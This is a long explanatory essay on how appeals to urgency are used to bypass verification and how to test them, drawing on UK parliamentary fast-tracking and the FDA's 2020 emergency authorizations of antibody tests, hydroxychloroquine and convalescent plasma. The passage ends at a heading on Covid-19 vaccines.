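# Appeals to urgency: how they are used to bypass verification, and how to scrutinize them

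## What an urgency claim asks for, and how to test it

An urgency claim is an argument that someone should skip, shorten or postpone a check because waiting would do too much harm. Drug companies make such claims to medicines regulators during epidemics, ministers to parliaments after a terrorist attack or a bank failure, suppliers to armies at war, and managers to their own engineers when a competitor is about to launch. The argument is often correct. For example, a vaccine that arrives after an epidemic is too late to protect people from it. *Fast-track Legislation* (2009), a House of Lords Constitution Committee report on bills that British governments hurry through Parliament, records that even JUSTICE, a campaign group critical of the practice, accepted that it would be irresponsible for Parliament to make no allowance for speed. But the argument is also easy to abuse, because the person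 making it usually wants approval as well as a quick decision.

Verification here means any check that lets someone other than the promoter find out whether a thing is safe, works or is worth its price. Examples include a clinical trial, a competitive tender, a certification flight and a committee's line-by-line reading of a bill. A company's own test results count as verification only if outsiders can inspect or repeat them.

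### Five ways round a check

The most direct way to bypass a check is to waive it. A government department does this when it gives a supplier a public contract without competition, known as a direct award, so there are no rival bids to show whether the price is fair. A regulator can instead keep the check but lower the standard. The US Food and Drug Administration does this with an emergency use authorization (EUA), which allows an unapproved medical product to be used in a declared emergency on less evidence than approval requires.

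Postponement keeps the same standard but puts the product into use before it is tested. The effect then depends largely on whether later decisions are tied to the result. In concurrent testing, people make or use the product while testing continues, and later steps, such as a larger order, depend on what the tests show. A promise to test later, with no such condition attached, doesn't oblige anyone to act. Narrowing the check is harder for an outsider to notice, because a check still takes place and produces a certificate. The testers examine the new component but not the system around it, or they study healthy adults when the drug is meant for frail people.

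Finally, the person claiming urgency may also be the one who certifies it. Steven Durno of the Law Society, the professional body for solicitors, told the House of Lords Constitution Committee that a minister can easily certify that a bill must be passed quickly, but that the certificate may express "a political judgment rather than an objective judgment".

Each of these is a matter of degree, though people pressing for speed tend to obscure this. Sir Joseph Pilling, a retired senior civil servant, told the same inquiry that it may be a mistake to see only a choice between normal and emergency procedures, since Parliament can also ask how expedited the procedure needs to be. Ruth Fox of the Hansard Society, a research body that studies Parliament, thought governments had often gone faster than the situation required, even when they had a case for going fast.

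### Well-founded, strategic and self-created urgency

Urgency is well-founded where the expected loss from waiting for the check exceeds the expected loss from acting without it. It is strategic where the claimant makes or exaggerates the claim because they gain from avoiding the check. It is self-created where the shortage of time is real but the claimant's own delay or lack of preparation caused it. The terms describe expected losses, motive and cause respectively, so all three can apply to one case. For example, hospital managers might ignore warnings about a failing scanner until it breaks down, then use the breakdown to skip the tender and buy the whole imaging suite they had wanted for years. Patients need a scanner at once, but the managers caused the emergency and are exploiting it.

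Sir John Chilcot, another retired senior civil servant, had seen this kind of mixture in government. He told the Lords inquiry that when an emergency bill is moving fast and officials have one or two things "from the back pocket" that they would like to add, the temptation to advise ministers to try it is "nearly irresistible". The committee responded by asking ministers to justify haste for each element of a bill separately. The same approach suits a contract or a product, since the scanner may be urgent when the rest of the suite is not.

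Urgency is harder to judge when the people claiming it caused it. David Miers, a professor of law, told the committee that governments should not use fast-track procedures for anything predictable or already flagged. This seems right as a rule of conduct, but it can be harsh as a test for granting exceptions, since a refusal may harm the patients and leave the managers unaffected. Always granting the exception, however, rewards delay. Public procurement law is strict and allows a direct award for urgency only if the buyer did not cause the urgency. Where no such law applies, it is probably better to grant the smallest exception that meets the need and make the delay itself subject to post-hoc review by an auditor, court, inquiry or legislature.

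### When acting before the check is better

A little algebra makes the comparison of costs explicit. Let p be the chance that the product is good, B the benefit it brings each week if it is good, H the harm it does each week if it is bad, K the harm that withdrawal cannot undo, and T the number of weeks the check takes. Suppose that the check gives the right answer, and that it takes just as long whether or not people are already using the product. After T weeks the two courses then come to the same thing: a good product is in use and a bad one is not. They differ only in what happened on the way. Waiting forgoes BT if the product is good. Acting first costs HT + K if it is bad. Weight each by its probability, and acting first is better only if

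pBT > (1 − p)(HT + K).

The left side is the expected benefit lost while the check runs. Take p = 0.3, B = 100, H = 20 and K = 500, in whatever unit suits the case. If the check takes eight weeks, the left side is 0.3 × 100 × 8 = 240 and the right side is 0.7 × (20 × 8 + 500) = 462, so it is better to wait. If the check takes 26 weeks, the sides are 780 and 714, so it is better to act. Each extra week of checking adds 30 to the expected loss from waiting and 14 to the expected harm from acting first. The difference of 16 a week takes about 22 weeks to add up to the expected permanent harm of 0.7 × 500 = 350, so acting first is better only if the check takes longer than that.

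The product in this example will probably turn out to be bad, but if the check takes 26 weeks, it is still right to release the product before checking. So a promoter with a weak product can have a sound urgency claim, and a later failure does not by itself prove that the haste was wrong. However, if p falls below one in six, the expected weekly harm exceeds the expected weekly benefit, and acting before the check is unjustified, however long the check takes.

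A small change in p also reverses the 26-week result. With p at 0.28 instead of 0.30, the sides are 728 and 734, and waiting is better. If K is left out, acting first is better however short the check. The promoter often supplies the estimate of p and has little reason to emphasize K, so anyone who accepts the promoter's figures has already accepted most of the promoter's argument.

T, the time the check takes, deserves as much suspicion, because people can often change it. Compared with knowing the truth on the first day, waiting for the 26-week check loses 780 units on average, acting first while that check runs loses 714, and waiting for an eight-week check of the same quality loses 240. If more staff or money could shorten the check that much, it would be worth spending up to 474 units to do it, and there would no longer be a case for skipping the check. Someone who argues that nobody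 can wait six months may therefore have shown only that the check needs to be faster.

The formula treats delay as a steady loss, but sometimes a benefit disappears all at once at a fixed deadline, such as when the planting season closes or the evacuation flight leaves. That one-time loss, L, is added to BT. In the eight-week example, acting first is better only if L exceeds 740. Anyone who relies on a deadline should therefore be able to name the date and roughly estimate L.

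### What waiting can and cannot teach

Waiting is valuable because of what can be learned in the meantime. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD manual of cost-benefit analysis, defines the term as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. In its example, a government can clear a forest for farming or preserve it. After a period of waiting, preservation turns out to be worth a total of either 320 or 60, while clearing the forest at that point yields 140. A government that waited can preserve the forest if preservation is worth 320 and clear it if preservation is worth 60, but clearing it at the start would have ruled out the chance of getting 320.

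The OECD attaches two conditions that bear on urgency claims. The first is that delay gains nothing if further information cannot resolve the ignorance. A check whose result would change nobody's decision also gains nothing, so a claimant who wants to drop it has a fair point. The second is that delay can itself do irreversible damage, as when governments wait for better climate science while the planet warms. Acting and waiting can then both cause permanent loss, and "better safe than sorry" does not settle which is safe.

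The decision rule also assumes that the check continues after release, so it fails when early release prevents the check from being finished. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2016) consider how this happens in medicine in *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies*. Once doctors use a treatment widely, a randomised trial, in which chance decides who receives it, may face ethical objections and attract too few volunteers, and the manufacturer has little incentive to pay for one. A bad product then stays in use far longer than T weeks. If it stays for N weeks, N replaces T on the right-hand side of the formula. In the 26-week example, if a bad product stays in use for two years, the expected loss from acting first is 1,806, against 780 for waiting. Waiting is the better choice once N exceeds about 31 weeks.

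For such cases, Claxton and colleagues describe approval "only in research", which means patients can have the treatment only within a suitable study. They argue that this can be right even when a treatment looks cost-effective and researchers could still study it after approval, if approval commits large costs that nobody can recover. New equipment with a long life is an example, since the hospital has paid for it whether or not the guidance later changes.

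Some evidence, though, comes only from use. Rare side effects may not appear until many people have taken a drug. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that the original argument for postponement, by the economists Arrow and Fisher, dealt with information that arrives over time whether or not the development goes ahead. When information does not arrive that way, waiting alone will not produce it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, therefore distinguishes waiting from running a pilot, which lets the firm learn at limited cost while keeping the later decision open. Staged release applies the same idea to products by giving access to a few users first and widening it only if nothing goes wrong. This limits H and K while the evidence comes in, provided that someone examines the evidence before widening access.

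### Why the bare claim carries little information

These calculations need honest inputs, and the promoter is often the person who knows most about them. Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses how much such messages can convey when a well-informed sender and a receiver want somewhat different things. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, the sender in effect reveals only the range in which the truth lies. The message can be more informative when their interests are closer.

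Suppose a minister wants a bill passed in two days, and Parliament would prefer to take five if the facts allowed it. Members might reasonably believe the minister that the bill is needed within days rather than months. They have much less reason to believe that it is needed in two days rather than five, because the minister would say two in either case. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the extremes. Full disclosure is possible when the two sides have identical interests, but when their interests are directly opposed, the outcome is no better than "babbling", in which the message has no connection with the facts.

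A plea of urgency is almost no evidence when the claimant gains from speed whether or not the case is sound. Suppose one potential claimant in five has a well-founded case, and all of them plead urgency because they lose nothing by it. A regulator who hears the plea should still put the chance of a good case at one in five. If a penalty for false pleas deterred three quarters of those with a poor case, then out of 100 potential claimants, 20 with a good case and 20 with a poor one would still come forward, and the chance would rise to one in two. A self-interested claimant isn't necessarily lying, but the plea alone shouldn't change the regulator's estimate, so the regulator needs other evidence.

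An urgency claim can rest on reasons that other people can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum, and at the other end communication in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. A supplier who writes that stocks will run out on 3 March, and publishes the stock figures, is much closer to the second end. A contrary case comes from Pilling, who helped in 1972 with the bill that brought Northern Ireland under direct rule from London. Pilling had to write speaking notes telling the Commons that the proposed amendments were terrible. The notes could not mention the real objection, which was that any amendment would stop the minister from travelling to Belfast on Maundy Thursday with the necessary powers. Parliament therefore had no chance to judge the deadline, which may have been a good one.

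An end date helps for a different reason. A sunset clause ends a power or permission on a set date unless someone renews it. A claimant with a temporary emergency gives up little by accepting one, while a claimant who wants to escape the check permanently gives up a great deal. Acceptance is therefore some evidence that the claimant isn't seeking a permanent escape, though it is weaker evidence if renewal is a formality. Liability works in the same way. A seller who will pay for the damage if the product fails has a reason not to exaggerate p, and a demand for immunity as well as speed is some evidence that the seller is exaggerating.

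The British government's steel law of April 2025 lacked such backing. Ministers recalled Parliament on a Saturday to obtain powers over British Steel's blast furnaces in Scunthorpe, which the owners were about to shut down. Ghazi recounts in *Anything but Ironclad* that the government published the bill less than two hours before the debates began, and that the Business Secretary called the legislation temporary. The threat to the furnaces may have been entirely real, but the Act contains no sunset clause, so the minister's assurance did not bind the government to give up the powers. After peers objected, the government promised Parliament regular updates but did not write that duty into law. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Laing of Elderslie contributions* (2025) reproduces a complaint from a member of the Constitution Committee that the government said in its notes on the bill that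 there was no end date and no review mechanism, without explaining either omission. The following month, the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Legislative standards of the Constitution Committee* (2025) restated that a government which leaves such provisions out of a fast-tracked bill should explain why.

### What time pressure does to judgement

Haste also affects the people who do the checking. *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* (van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues, 2020) describes an Australian experiment in which 109 people (85 final-year medical students, 16 physicians and 8 nurses) answered 16 clinical questions, first from their own knowledge and then with a search engine for medical literature. In the second round, each question had a visible countdown of three, six or nine minutes. After every question, the participants rated whether they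 had had enough time.

When participants reported low time pressure, consulting the literature raised the share of correct answers from 36.1% to 64.7%. When they reported high pressure, it raised the share only from 30.7% to 41.0%. (These figures come from the paper's counts of answers and differ from the gains given in its abstract.) Checking under high pressure still helped on average, but the gain was about a third as large, and participants were more likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong one.

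Time limits were assigned at random, but the published comparison groups the answers by how pressed people said they felt. People who find a question hard tend to feel short of time and to get it wrong, so difficulty may account for part of the gap. The high-pressure answers were already somewhat worse in the first round, when nobody enforced a limit. Participants also worked unsupervised and could have looked elsewhere for help.

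Other studies of doctors had mixed results. The review *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning* describes an experiment with 42 physicians. Those who were made to feel behind schedule worked faster and diagnosed less accurately, but the review also cites two studies that did not find this. In *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, emergency physicians under time pressure worked faster, and how often they listed the expected diagnosis did not change by a statistically significant amount. Experienced people can evidently save some time without losing accuracy, at least on familiar problems.

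A deadline can also attract attention when it has no practical effect. Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied how people choose between urgent and important tasks in *The Mere Urgency Effect*. According to Government Executive (2018), participants had ten minutes for a task that took three, yet the short deadline still drew them to the task that paid less, in one version $20 instead of $25.

This applies only partly to a regulator or a ministry, because an agency works over weeks, can add staff, and has procedures that do not depend on one person staying calm. The firmer lesson is that a check can remain in name but lose most of its use, and testimony from institutions supports this. The Clerk of the House of Commons told the House of Lords Constitution Committee that in the most extreme cases of fast-tracking, outside organisations have in practice no ability to comment on a bill. It is harder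 to establish whether worse laws result. The Law Society told the committee that rushed legislation is invariably bad, but when asked for examples that had proved redundant or unworkable, its witness could name only the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991.

### Questions to put to an urgency claim

The Lords committee ended with eight questions for any minister who wants to fast-track a bill, including whether existing law is already sufficient. The following version also applies to products, contracts and software.

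- What is lost, and by what date? A claimant who can name neither has given the listener nothing to test.
- Who set the deadline? An epidemic sets its own pace, but a parliamentary recess or a rival's launch date is somebody's choice, and a shortage may be the claimant's own doing. The committee noted several bills that passed the Commons in a single day and then went through the Lords at normal speed. Some people took this as a sign that the rush had been unnecessary, though the committee pointed out that governments also have less control over the timetable in the Lords.
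- Can the check go faster, or run alongside use? If it runs alongside, someone needs to make sure that release does not take away the volunteers, the money or the incentive to finish it.
- Can the step be undone? This asks for an estimate of K, and also whether anyone would in practice withdraw a product that people had come to rely on.
- Who gains from speed, and would they still gain if the product turned out to be bad?
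- What minimum check remains, and does someone other than the promoter carry it out?
- When does the exception end, and who reviews it? The time to settle both is before the exception begins, while the claimant still needs something from the people granting it.

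## The malaria drug, the plasma and the antibody tests that US regulators let through in 2020

The 2020 pandemic was clearly an emergency, so the disputes over the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are about how much evidence it gave up and what patients got in return. Between March and August, the agency let companies sell antibody tests without review, authorized a malaria drug on almost no evidence from humans, and authorized blood plasma from recovered patients on data with no untreated group for comparison. A British trial that began in March showed how fast doctors could collect the missing evidence. In February, the FDA had been too restrictive, relying on a single test for the virus that many laboratories could not use.

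### What the law asks of an emergency product

In the early 2000s the Defense Department ordered service members to take an anthrax vaccine that the FDA had not approved against airborne anthrax, until a court halted the programme. Congress responded by creating the emergency use authorization (EUA), which it wrote to cover civilian emergencies too. This history comes from The Regulatory Review's *Cutting Corners on COVID-19 Treatments*, a summary of an article by law professors Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021).

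The first steps happen outside the FDA. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies*, the secretary of health, defense or homeland security usually first determines that there is an emergency or a significant potential for one. The health secretary then declares that the circumstances justify emergency use. The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* page lists four such declarations for Covid-19. The one for diagnostic tests took effect on 4 February 2020 and the one for drugs on 27 March.

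Once a declaration is in force, the FDA can authorize a product only if it reaches four conclusions:

- The disease is serious or life-threatening.
- It is reasonable to believe, on all the scientific evidence available, that the product "may be effective".
- The known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks.
- There is no adequate, approved and available alternative. In FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017), its guidance on the procedure, the agency explains that an approved product may count as unavailable if there is too little of it to meet the need.

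The evidence must include controlled trials only "if available", so a product can qualify without any.

Ordinary approval of a drug requires "substantial evidence" that it will have the effect its maker claims. The U.S. Code defines this as adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug works. One good trial can be enough if other evidence confirms it. The FDA must refuse ordinary approval if it has too little information to tell whether a drug is safe, but in an emergency it weighs the unknown risks against the possible benefits. *The evidence base for emergency use authorizations for COVID-19 treatments* (Knowlson, Byrne and colleagues, 2023) reports that review takes around a year for full approval and about a month for an emergency use authorization.

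For an unapproved product, the FDA must, as far as practicable, require reports of side effects. It may also require data on whether the product works, but it doesn't have to. The agency must review the authorization periodically, and the authorization lasts until the FDA revokes it or the declaration ends. The law commits these decisions to "agency discretion", which leaves the courts little room to overturn them.

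### Antibody tests without any review

An antibody test looks for signs of an immune response, so it can suggest that someone has had Covid-19 but can't reliably show whether they have it now. On 16 March 2020 the FDA let companies sell these tests without any review, which even an EUA requires. According to MedTech Dive, a company only had to validate its own test, notify the agency and tell users that the FDA had not reviewed it. As a safeguard, the FDA restricted the tests to certified laboratories and expected their staff to judge how well a test performed.

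By the end of March, 37 manufacturers had notified the agency, and by the end of April, 164 had. Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, the senior officials responsible for the policy, later explained in the *New England Journal of Medicine* what had gone wrong. Government officials promoted the tests as a way to reopen the economy, and insurers paid for uses that the science did not support. Many sellers were marketing products made by other, typically foreign, companies. False claims and falsified data were much more common among antibody tests than among tests for current infection.

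Even an antibody test whose maker reported its accuracy honestly could mislead people who used it this way. Suppose that 5% of a city has had the virus, and that a test detects 90% of past infections but also gives a positive result for 5% of everyone else. Among 2,000 people, 100 have had the virus and 90 of them test positive, but so do 95 of the other 1,900. More than half of the 185 positive results are wrong, so anyone who goes back to work because of a positive result may not have the immunity they are relying on.

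Reviewing the antibody tests for a few weeks would have done little harm. Their results were of little use in treating patients, and researchers measuring how far the virus had spread needed a few good tests rather than 164 suppliers. The FDA had a better reason for speed than some of the sellers did, because it had seen evidence that people without symptoms were spreading the virus and wanted to learn how many people had already been infected. But estimating that number required accuracy at least as much as speed.

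The agency reversed the policy in May. It removed 225 tests from its website, sent 15 warning letters and placed import alerts on 88 companies. Quartz reports that some immunologists thought the new criteria were still too lax. Shuren and Stenzel wrote that if they had known then what they had since learned, they would not have allowed the tests onto the market without FDA review, "even within the limits we initially imposed".

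### Hydroxychloroquine

On 28 March, the day after the declaration for drugs took effect, the FDA authorized two old malaria drugs, hydroxychloroquine and the related chloroquine, for hospital patients with Covid-19. In its authorization letter, the agency cited "limited in-vitro and anecdotal clinical data in case series", meaning laboratory experiments and reports on a few patients without a comparison group. Knowlson and colleagues searched for clinical research published in the preceding six months and found nothing stronger than a single case study. Their finding slightly understates the evidence, because a French team had already reported on 36 patients. But according to Dong, Shamsuddin and colleagues (2021), in *Current COVID-19 treatments*, that trial was designed to measure the amount of virus in the airways, which does not show whether fewer patients die.

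Parasidis and colleagues attribute the decision to pressure from the White House. According to The Regulatory Review's summary of their account, the administration pressed the FDA for quick regulatory "wins", and White House and health department officials took part in the agency's decisions to an unprecedented degree. Seven former FDA commissioners publicly objected to the interference. If the account is right, the urgency claim was partly strategic, although the emergency was real and many doctors hoped the drug would work.

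The case for the authorization was reasonable, but its estimate of benefit was weak. Patients were dying, no approved treatment existed, and doctors had long experience of hydroxychloroquine's side effects in malaria and rheumatic disease. The FDA also limited the authorization to patients for whom a clinical trial was unavailable or not feasible. A known safety record helps to set a limit on the likely harm, but it doesn't make a drug more likely to work. This record also came from patients with other diseases, and the drug can disturb the heart's rhythm, which could matter more in people already seriously ill.

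*Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19* (Axfors, Schmitt and colleagues, 2021) reports that use outside trials rose steeply after the authorization. It cites a group of 1,376 hospital patients in New York City in March and April, of whom 59% received hydroxychloroquine. The EUA doesn't fully explain this use. American doctors could have prescribed the drug anyway, because they may prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved purpose, and some countries that had no EUA also recommended it. But the authorization probably made the drug look better supported than it was.

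### The trial that started in ten days

Britain faced the same shortage of treatments and put its effort into a trial, RECOVERY. Researchers at the University of Oxford began drafting the protocol on 9 March 2020, applied for ethical and regulatory approval on 13 March, and enrolled the first patient on 19 March, nine days before the FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine. By the end of the month they had 151 patients in 30 hospitals, and during the April peak more than 400 joined in a day (Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues, 2022, *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*).

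The design was simple enough for overstretched hospitals. The trial randomly assigned patients to usual care alone or usual care plus one of four drugs, with twice as many on usual care alone as on any one drug. The main outcome was death within 28 days, and staff filled in a single follow-up form. With about a quarter of patients dying, the researchers calculated that 2,000 patients on a drug and 4,000 on usual care alone would give them a 90% chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction in deaths. No single hospital could have enrolled that many patients in a few months.

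In late May the trial itself came under pressure to hurry, this time to stop. A study of hospital records in the *Lancet* on 22 May linked hydroxychloroquine to 34% higher mortality, and the British medicines regulator told the researchers to end recruitment to that arm immediately. The regulator also asked for the interim death figures, which only the trial's independent monitoring committee could see. The committee had already noticed slightly more deaths on the drug, but too few to settle the question. After a holiday weekend of argument it kept the figures confidential, and recruitment continued. The *Lancet* study was retracted two weeks later. (Sandercock and colleagues sat on that committee, so theirs is one side of the dispute, but the retraction supports them.)

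On 4 June the committee concluded that the data all but excluded even a modest benefit, and the researchers announced the result the next day. In the final analysis, 421 of 1,561 patients on hydroxychloroquine had died (27.0%), against 790 of 3,155 on usual care (25.0%). A rough calculation from these counts gives a range from about one fewer to five more deaths per 100 patients treated. Axfors and colleagues pooled 26 trials with 10,012 patients and found that the odds of death were 11% higher on the drug, with a margin of error from 2% to 20%. Most of those patients came from RECOVERY and another large trial, which both used fairly high doses, and the finding may not apply to people treated at home.

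The FDA revoked the authorization on 15 June, ten days after the announcement. When people said in March that patients could not wait for a trial, the wait turned out to be just under ten weeks. They couldn't have known that, and without RECOVERY the wait would have been longer. But how long the trial took depended on how many patients joined it, and each patient who took the drug outside a trial added almost nothing to the evidence on whether it worked.

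RECOVERY also showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators and by about a fifth among others who needed extra oxygen. It did not reduce deaths among patients who needed no oxygen, and an interim analysis in late May had suggested that it significantly harmed them. Releasing dexamethasone for general use early would have saved some patients but exposed others to possible harm, and without a comparison group doctors would have struggled to tell which patients it helped and which it might harm. The researchers closed recruitment on 8 June and announced the result on 16 June.

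### Convalescent plasma and the 35 in 100

Convalescent plasma is the liquid part of blood donated by people who have recovered from an infection, and it contains their antibodies. Doctors have transfused it since the 1890s. The FDA authorized it for hospital patients on 23 August 2020. By then, many Americans had already received it through an expanded access programme, which provides an experimental treatment outside a trial. It eventually treated more than 94,000 people, but all of them received plasma, so the programme could not show how they would have fared without it.

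Researchers instead compared doses by measuring antibodies in leftover samples of the plasma given to about 3,000 patients. They found that mortality fell as the antibody level rose, and the FDA got a similar result with a different antibody test. This was better evidence than the agency had for hydroxychloroquine. Doctors did not know the antibody level when they gave the plasma, so they could not have saved the strongest units for the healthiest patients. But the researchers were comparing strong plasma with weak plasma, which might have been useless or even harmful. The benefit also appeared only in some patients. In the FDA's analysis, these were people under 80 who were not on a ventilator and who received plasma within three days of symptoms starting, according to *The emergency use authorization for COVID-19 convalescent plasma reduced mortality* (Paneth, Casadevall and Joyner, 2023).

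At the White House announcement, FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn said that plasma would have saved 35 of 100 people sick with Covid-19. The 35% was a relative reduction in deaths among patients who received strong plasma, compared with patients who received weak plasma. If 12 of every 100 patients on weak plasma die, a 35% reduction lowers that to about eight, so strong plasma saves about four in 100. In this example, Hahn's claim overstated the benefit roughly ninefold. Hahn, whose agency was supposed to check such claims, accepted the next day that the criticism was justified.

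Two small randomised trials of plasma already existed. Both had stopped early, and neither found a statistically significant effect on its main outcome. Paneth and colleagues pooled them and counted 14 deaths among 94 patients given plasma and 23 among 93 not given it, a 40% reduction that chance could still plausibly explain. Dong and colleagues report that a later Indian trial of 464 patients found no benefit, with 19% of the plasma group dying or becoming severely ill, against 18% of the others. The RECOVERY trial later tested plasma in more than 11,000 patients, and 24% died in each group.

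Paneth and colleagues argue that this last result does not settle whether plasma works. They point out that 494 patients in RECOVERY's plasma arm never received any, and that some patients had been ill for up to 14 days, when donor antibodies come too late. The missed transfusions would only slightly dilute a real effect, since they affected fewer than one in ten patients in the plasma arm. The timing is a better objection, because two later trials found that early plasma helped people who were not yet in hospital, and a reanalysis of RECOVERY suggested a benefit for patients who were treated in their first week of illness and had no antibodies of their own.

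But the same objection counts against the authorization, which covered hospital patients and had no time limit. It also weakens some of the evidence for plasma. Paneth and colleagues cite an improvement among the less ill patients in an early Chinese trial, but patients entered that trial a median of 30 days after their first symptoms. Joyner, who led the study of antibody levels, had a professional stake in the answer. On the fairest reading, the FDA had grounds to think plasma "may be effective", which is all the law asks, but the public heard that it was a proven lifesaver. The FDA has since revoked the authorization.

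### Whether authorizations discouraged trials

Patients can be sure of getting a treatment under an EUA, whereas in a trial they would get it only by chance. EUAs also involve less paperwork. *Role of CTSA institutes and academic medical centers in facilitating preapproval access* explains that treatment under an EUA needs no ethics board review and that a fact sheet replaces written consent. Knowlson and colleagues therefore warn that EUAs may discourage people from joining trials and so delay better treatment. *Therapeutic Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) During Pandemics* likewise argues that authorizations issued too early undermined the search for definitive evidence.

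Paneth and colleagues reply with Knowlson's own counts. Across the eight treatments in the review, journals published more than four times as many randomised trials after the authorizations as before them. For plasma, they published two before and 18 after. Paneth and colleagues conclude that an EUA may encourage trials by drawing attention to a promising treatment.

The counts cannot support that conclusion. The review covered the six months before each authorization but, for plasma, the 13 months after it. Trials also take months to run and publish, so some of those counted as "after" must have begun before the authorization. The review also included trials from all over the world, even from countries where an American authorization did not affect access. A fair test would compare trial recruitment at American hospitals just before and just after an EUA, ideally alongside recruitment for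 a treatment that had no EUA.

The effect would be difficult to isolate from recruitment figures for hydroxychloroquine trials. Axfors and colleagues list an American trial that aimed for 626 patients and stopped after 128, which fits the warning. But they also list a Danish trial that aimed for 1,500 and contributed two, and Denmark was outside the FDA's authority. Researchers worldwide launched almost 700 Covid-19 trials in the first quarter of 2020, about one in five of them on hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine, and many therefore competed for the same patients. After RECOVERY's result and the FDA's revocation, recruitment became harder still, for the good reason that the drug no longer looked promising.

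The EUAs plausibly harmed trials, but nobody has measured the harm well. The scattering of patients across small studies probably did more damage. The FDA had tools against both problems. Its 2017 guidance already encouraged companies to plan controlled trials that would run alongside an EUA or replace it, and the law let the agency attach data-collection conditions to an EUA. Parasidis and colleagues would go further, requiring rigorous trials before an EUA and making its continuation depend on further studies. They suggest that Congress consider making those further studies compulsory. Requiring rigorous trials first could have kept any drug from patients for months. Requiring further studies after an EUA would be a form of concurrent testing and would not delay patients' initial access.

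### When the check did the damage

The case for speed in 2020 was strongest for tests for current infection, and here the FDA was at first too slow. It expected the test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to meet the country's early needs. The health department's inspector general, HHS OIG, found that many laboratories could not use that test for weeks, while the FDA had authorized no other. The FDA was also slow to realize how little testing public health laboratories were doing, partly because it had limited contact with them.

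A delay of a few weeks does more harm at the start of an epidemic than later. If infections double every four days, 100 undetected cases become nearly 4,000 in three weeks. These figures are an illustration, not an estimate of what happened. The actual harm depends on how many cases the extra tests would have found and whether officials would have acted on them. The example still shows why a delay that is tolerable for an antibody test can be disastrous for a diagnostic test. In February, the alternative to a moderately accurate diagnostic test would have been no test at all.

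The FDA then loosened its rules and allowed laboratories to use many tests before it had reviewed them. *COVID-19* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concludes that this helped increase supply early in the pandemic. The test shortage justified the urgency behind the new policy, but the government had contributed to the shortage by relying on one test.

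The exception did not cover home tests. Companies still needed an EUA for them, and the FDA did not authorize one for sale without a prescription until December 2020. The agency had reason for caution, because people may misread a home test with no trained person present, and a false negative may send an infectious person to work. But laboratory accuracy was a demanding standard to compare home tests with. Suppose a home test misses one infected person in five. Of ten infected people who would otherwise have had no test, eight learn that they should stay at home and two are falsely reassured. Unless those two become much less careful as a result, the test does more good than harm. The balance changes if people use the home test instead of a better one they could have had.

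The FDA decided to consider every EUA request for a test, and the inspector general found that it received a record number, many of them poor and from developers who did not know its procedures. The agency had to write templates and change its review process to cope. A regulator that considers every request in an emergency may have less time for the applicants with a good product.

### What the auditors found and what changed

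By November 2020 the FDA had issued four EUAs for Covid-19 treatments, and outsiders could not always tell why. GAO's *COVID-19* (2020) found that the agency did not consistently publish its scientific reviews of safety and effectiveness for EUAs, although it did for newly approved drugs. The law required only a public notice with an explanation, which could leave out the data. This made it hard for doctors to distinguish an authorization based on a good trial from one based on anecdotes, and hard for anyone to detect political pressure. The emergency did not require this secrecy, since the FDA had to assess the evidence anyway and could publish its assessment without delaying a decision.

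GAO recommended that the FDA find a way to disclose these reviews for all treatments and vaccines. The health department neither agreed nor disagreed, but the FDA publicly committed to transparency on the day the report came out. It then released reviews for one earlier treatment and the next two it authorized, and detailed memos on the first two vaccines. Disclosing the reviews took less time than the other reforms that followed and gave outsiders more to check. GAO has closed the recommendation as implemented.

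The EUAs had a weak record overall. CIDRAP's *Most COVID-related EUAs backed by low-quality data, review finds* reports on a research letter in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, which found that the FDA revoked authorizations for 17 Covid-19 products because of problems with effectiveness or safety. Its authors accept poor data at the beginning of a pandemic but think standards should rise later. The revocations show that the FDA does use its power to withdraw authorizations, though it did not always do so. The Regulatory Review mentions an Abbott rapid test that stayed authorized after studies found that it missed 20% of infections.

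HHS OIG concluded that the FDA's efforts to make tests more available often risked lowering their quality. It made six recommendations, including ready-made application templates for future outbreaks and formal channels for communicating with laboratories, and the FDA accepted all of them. Shuren and Stenzel made a more ambitious proposal, to have a facility for evaluating tests in place before the next outbreak. The FDA and the National Cancer Institute had built one during the pandemic to evaluate antibody tests independently, using panels of samples. With such a facility ready, the government could check tests quickly and developers would not have to hunt for patient samples.

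The FDA was slow to end its leniency. On 30 September 2021, laboratories could still use 370 tests that the agency had not reviewed, even though hundreds of authorized ones were available. FDA officials told GAO that the risks had begun to outweigh the benefits as the number of authorized tests grew, but the agency did not start to phase out the policy until that November. It had no rule for when such an exception should begin or end. GAO asked it to write one, and in May 2024 the FDA published draft guidance on the factors it would consider and promised to review any future exception periodically. In February 2025, GAO still listed the recommendation as partially addressed.

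## Covid-19 vaccines: speed without dropping the trials

The vaccine programmes of 2020 cut years from the usual process while keeping the large randomised trial. A vaccine typically takes ten years or longer to develop, according to GAO, but the first two Covid-19 vaccines in the United States reached the public less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus. Companies saved most of that time by overlapping steps usually done one after another, and governments covered much of the financial risk. The main dispute over verification concerned the last few weeks, when the FDA insisted on two months of follow-up and the White House objected.

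### How the companies saved time

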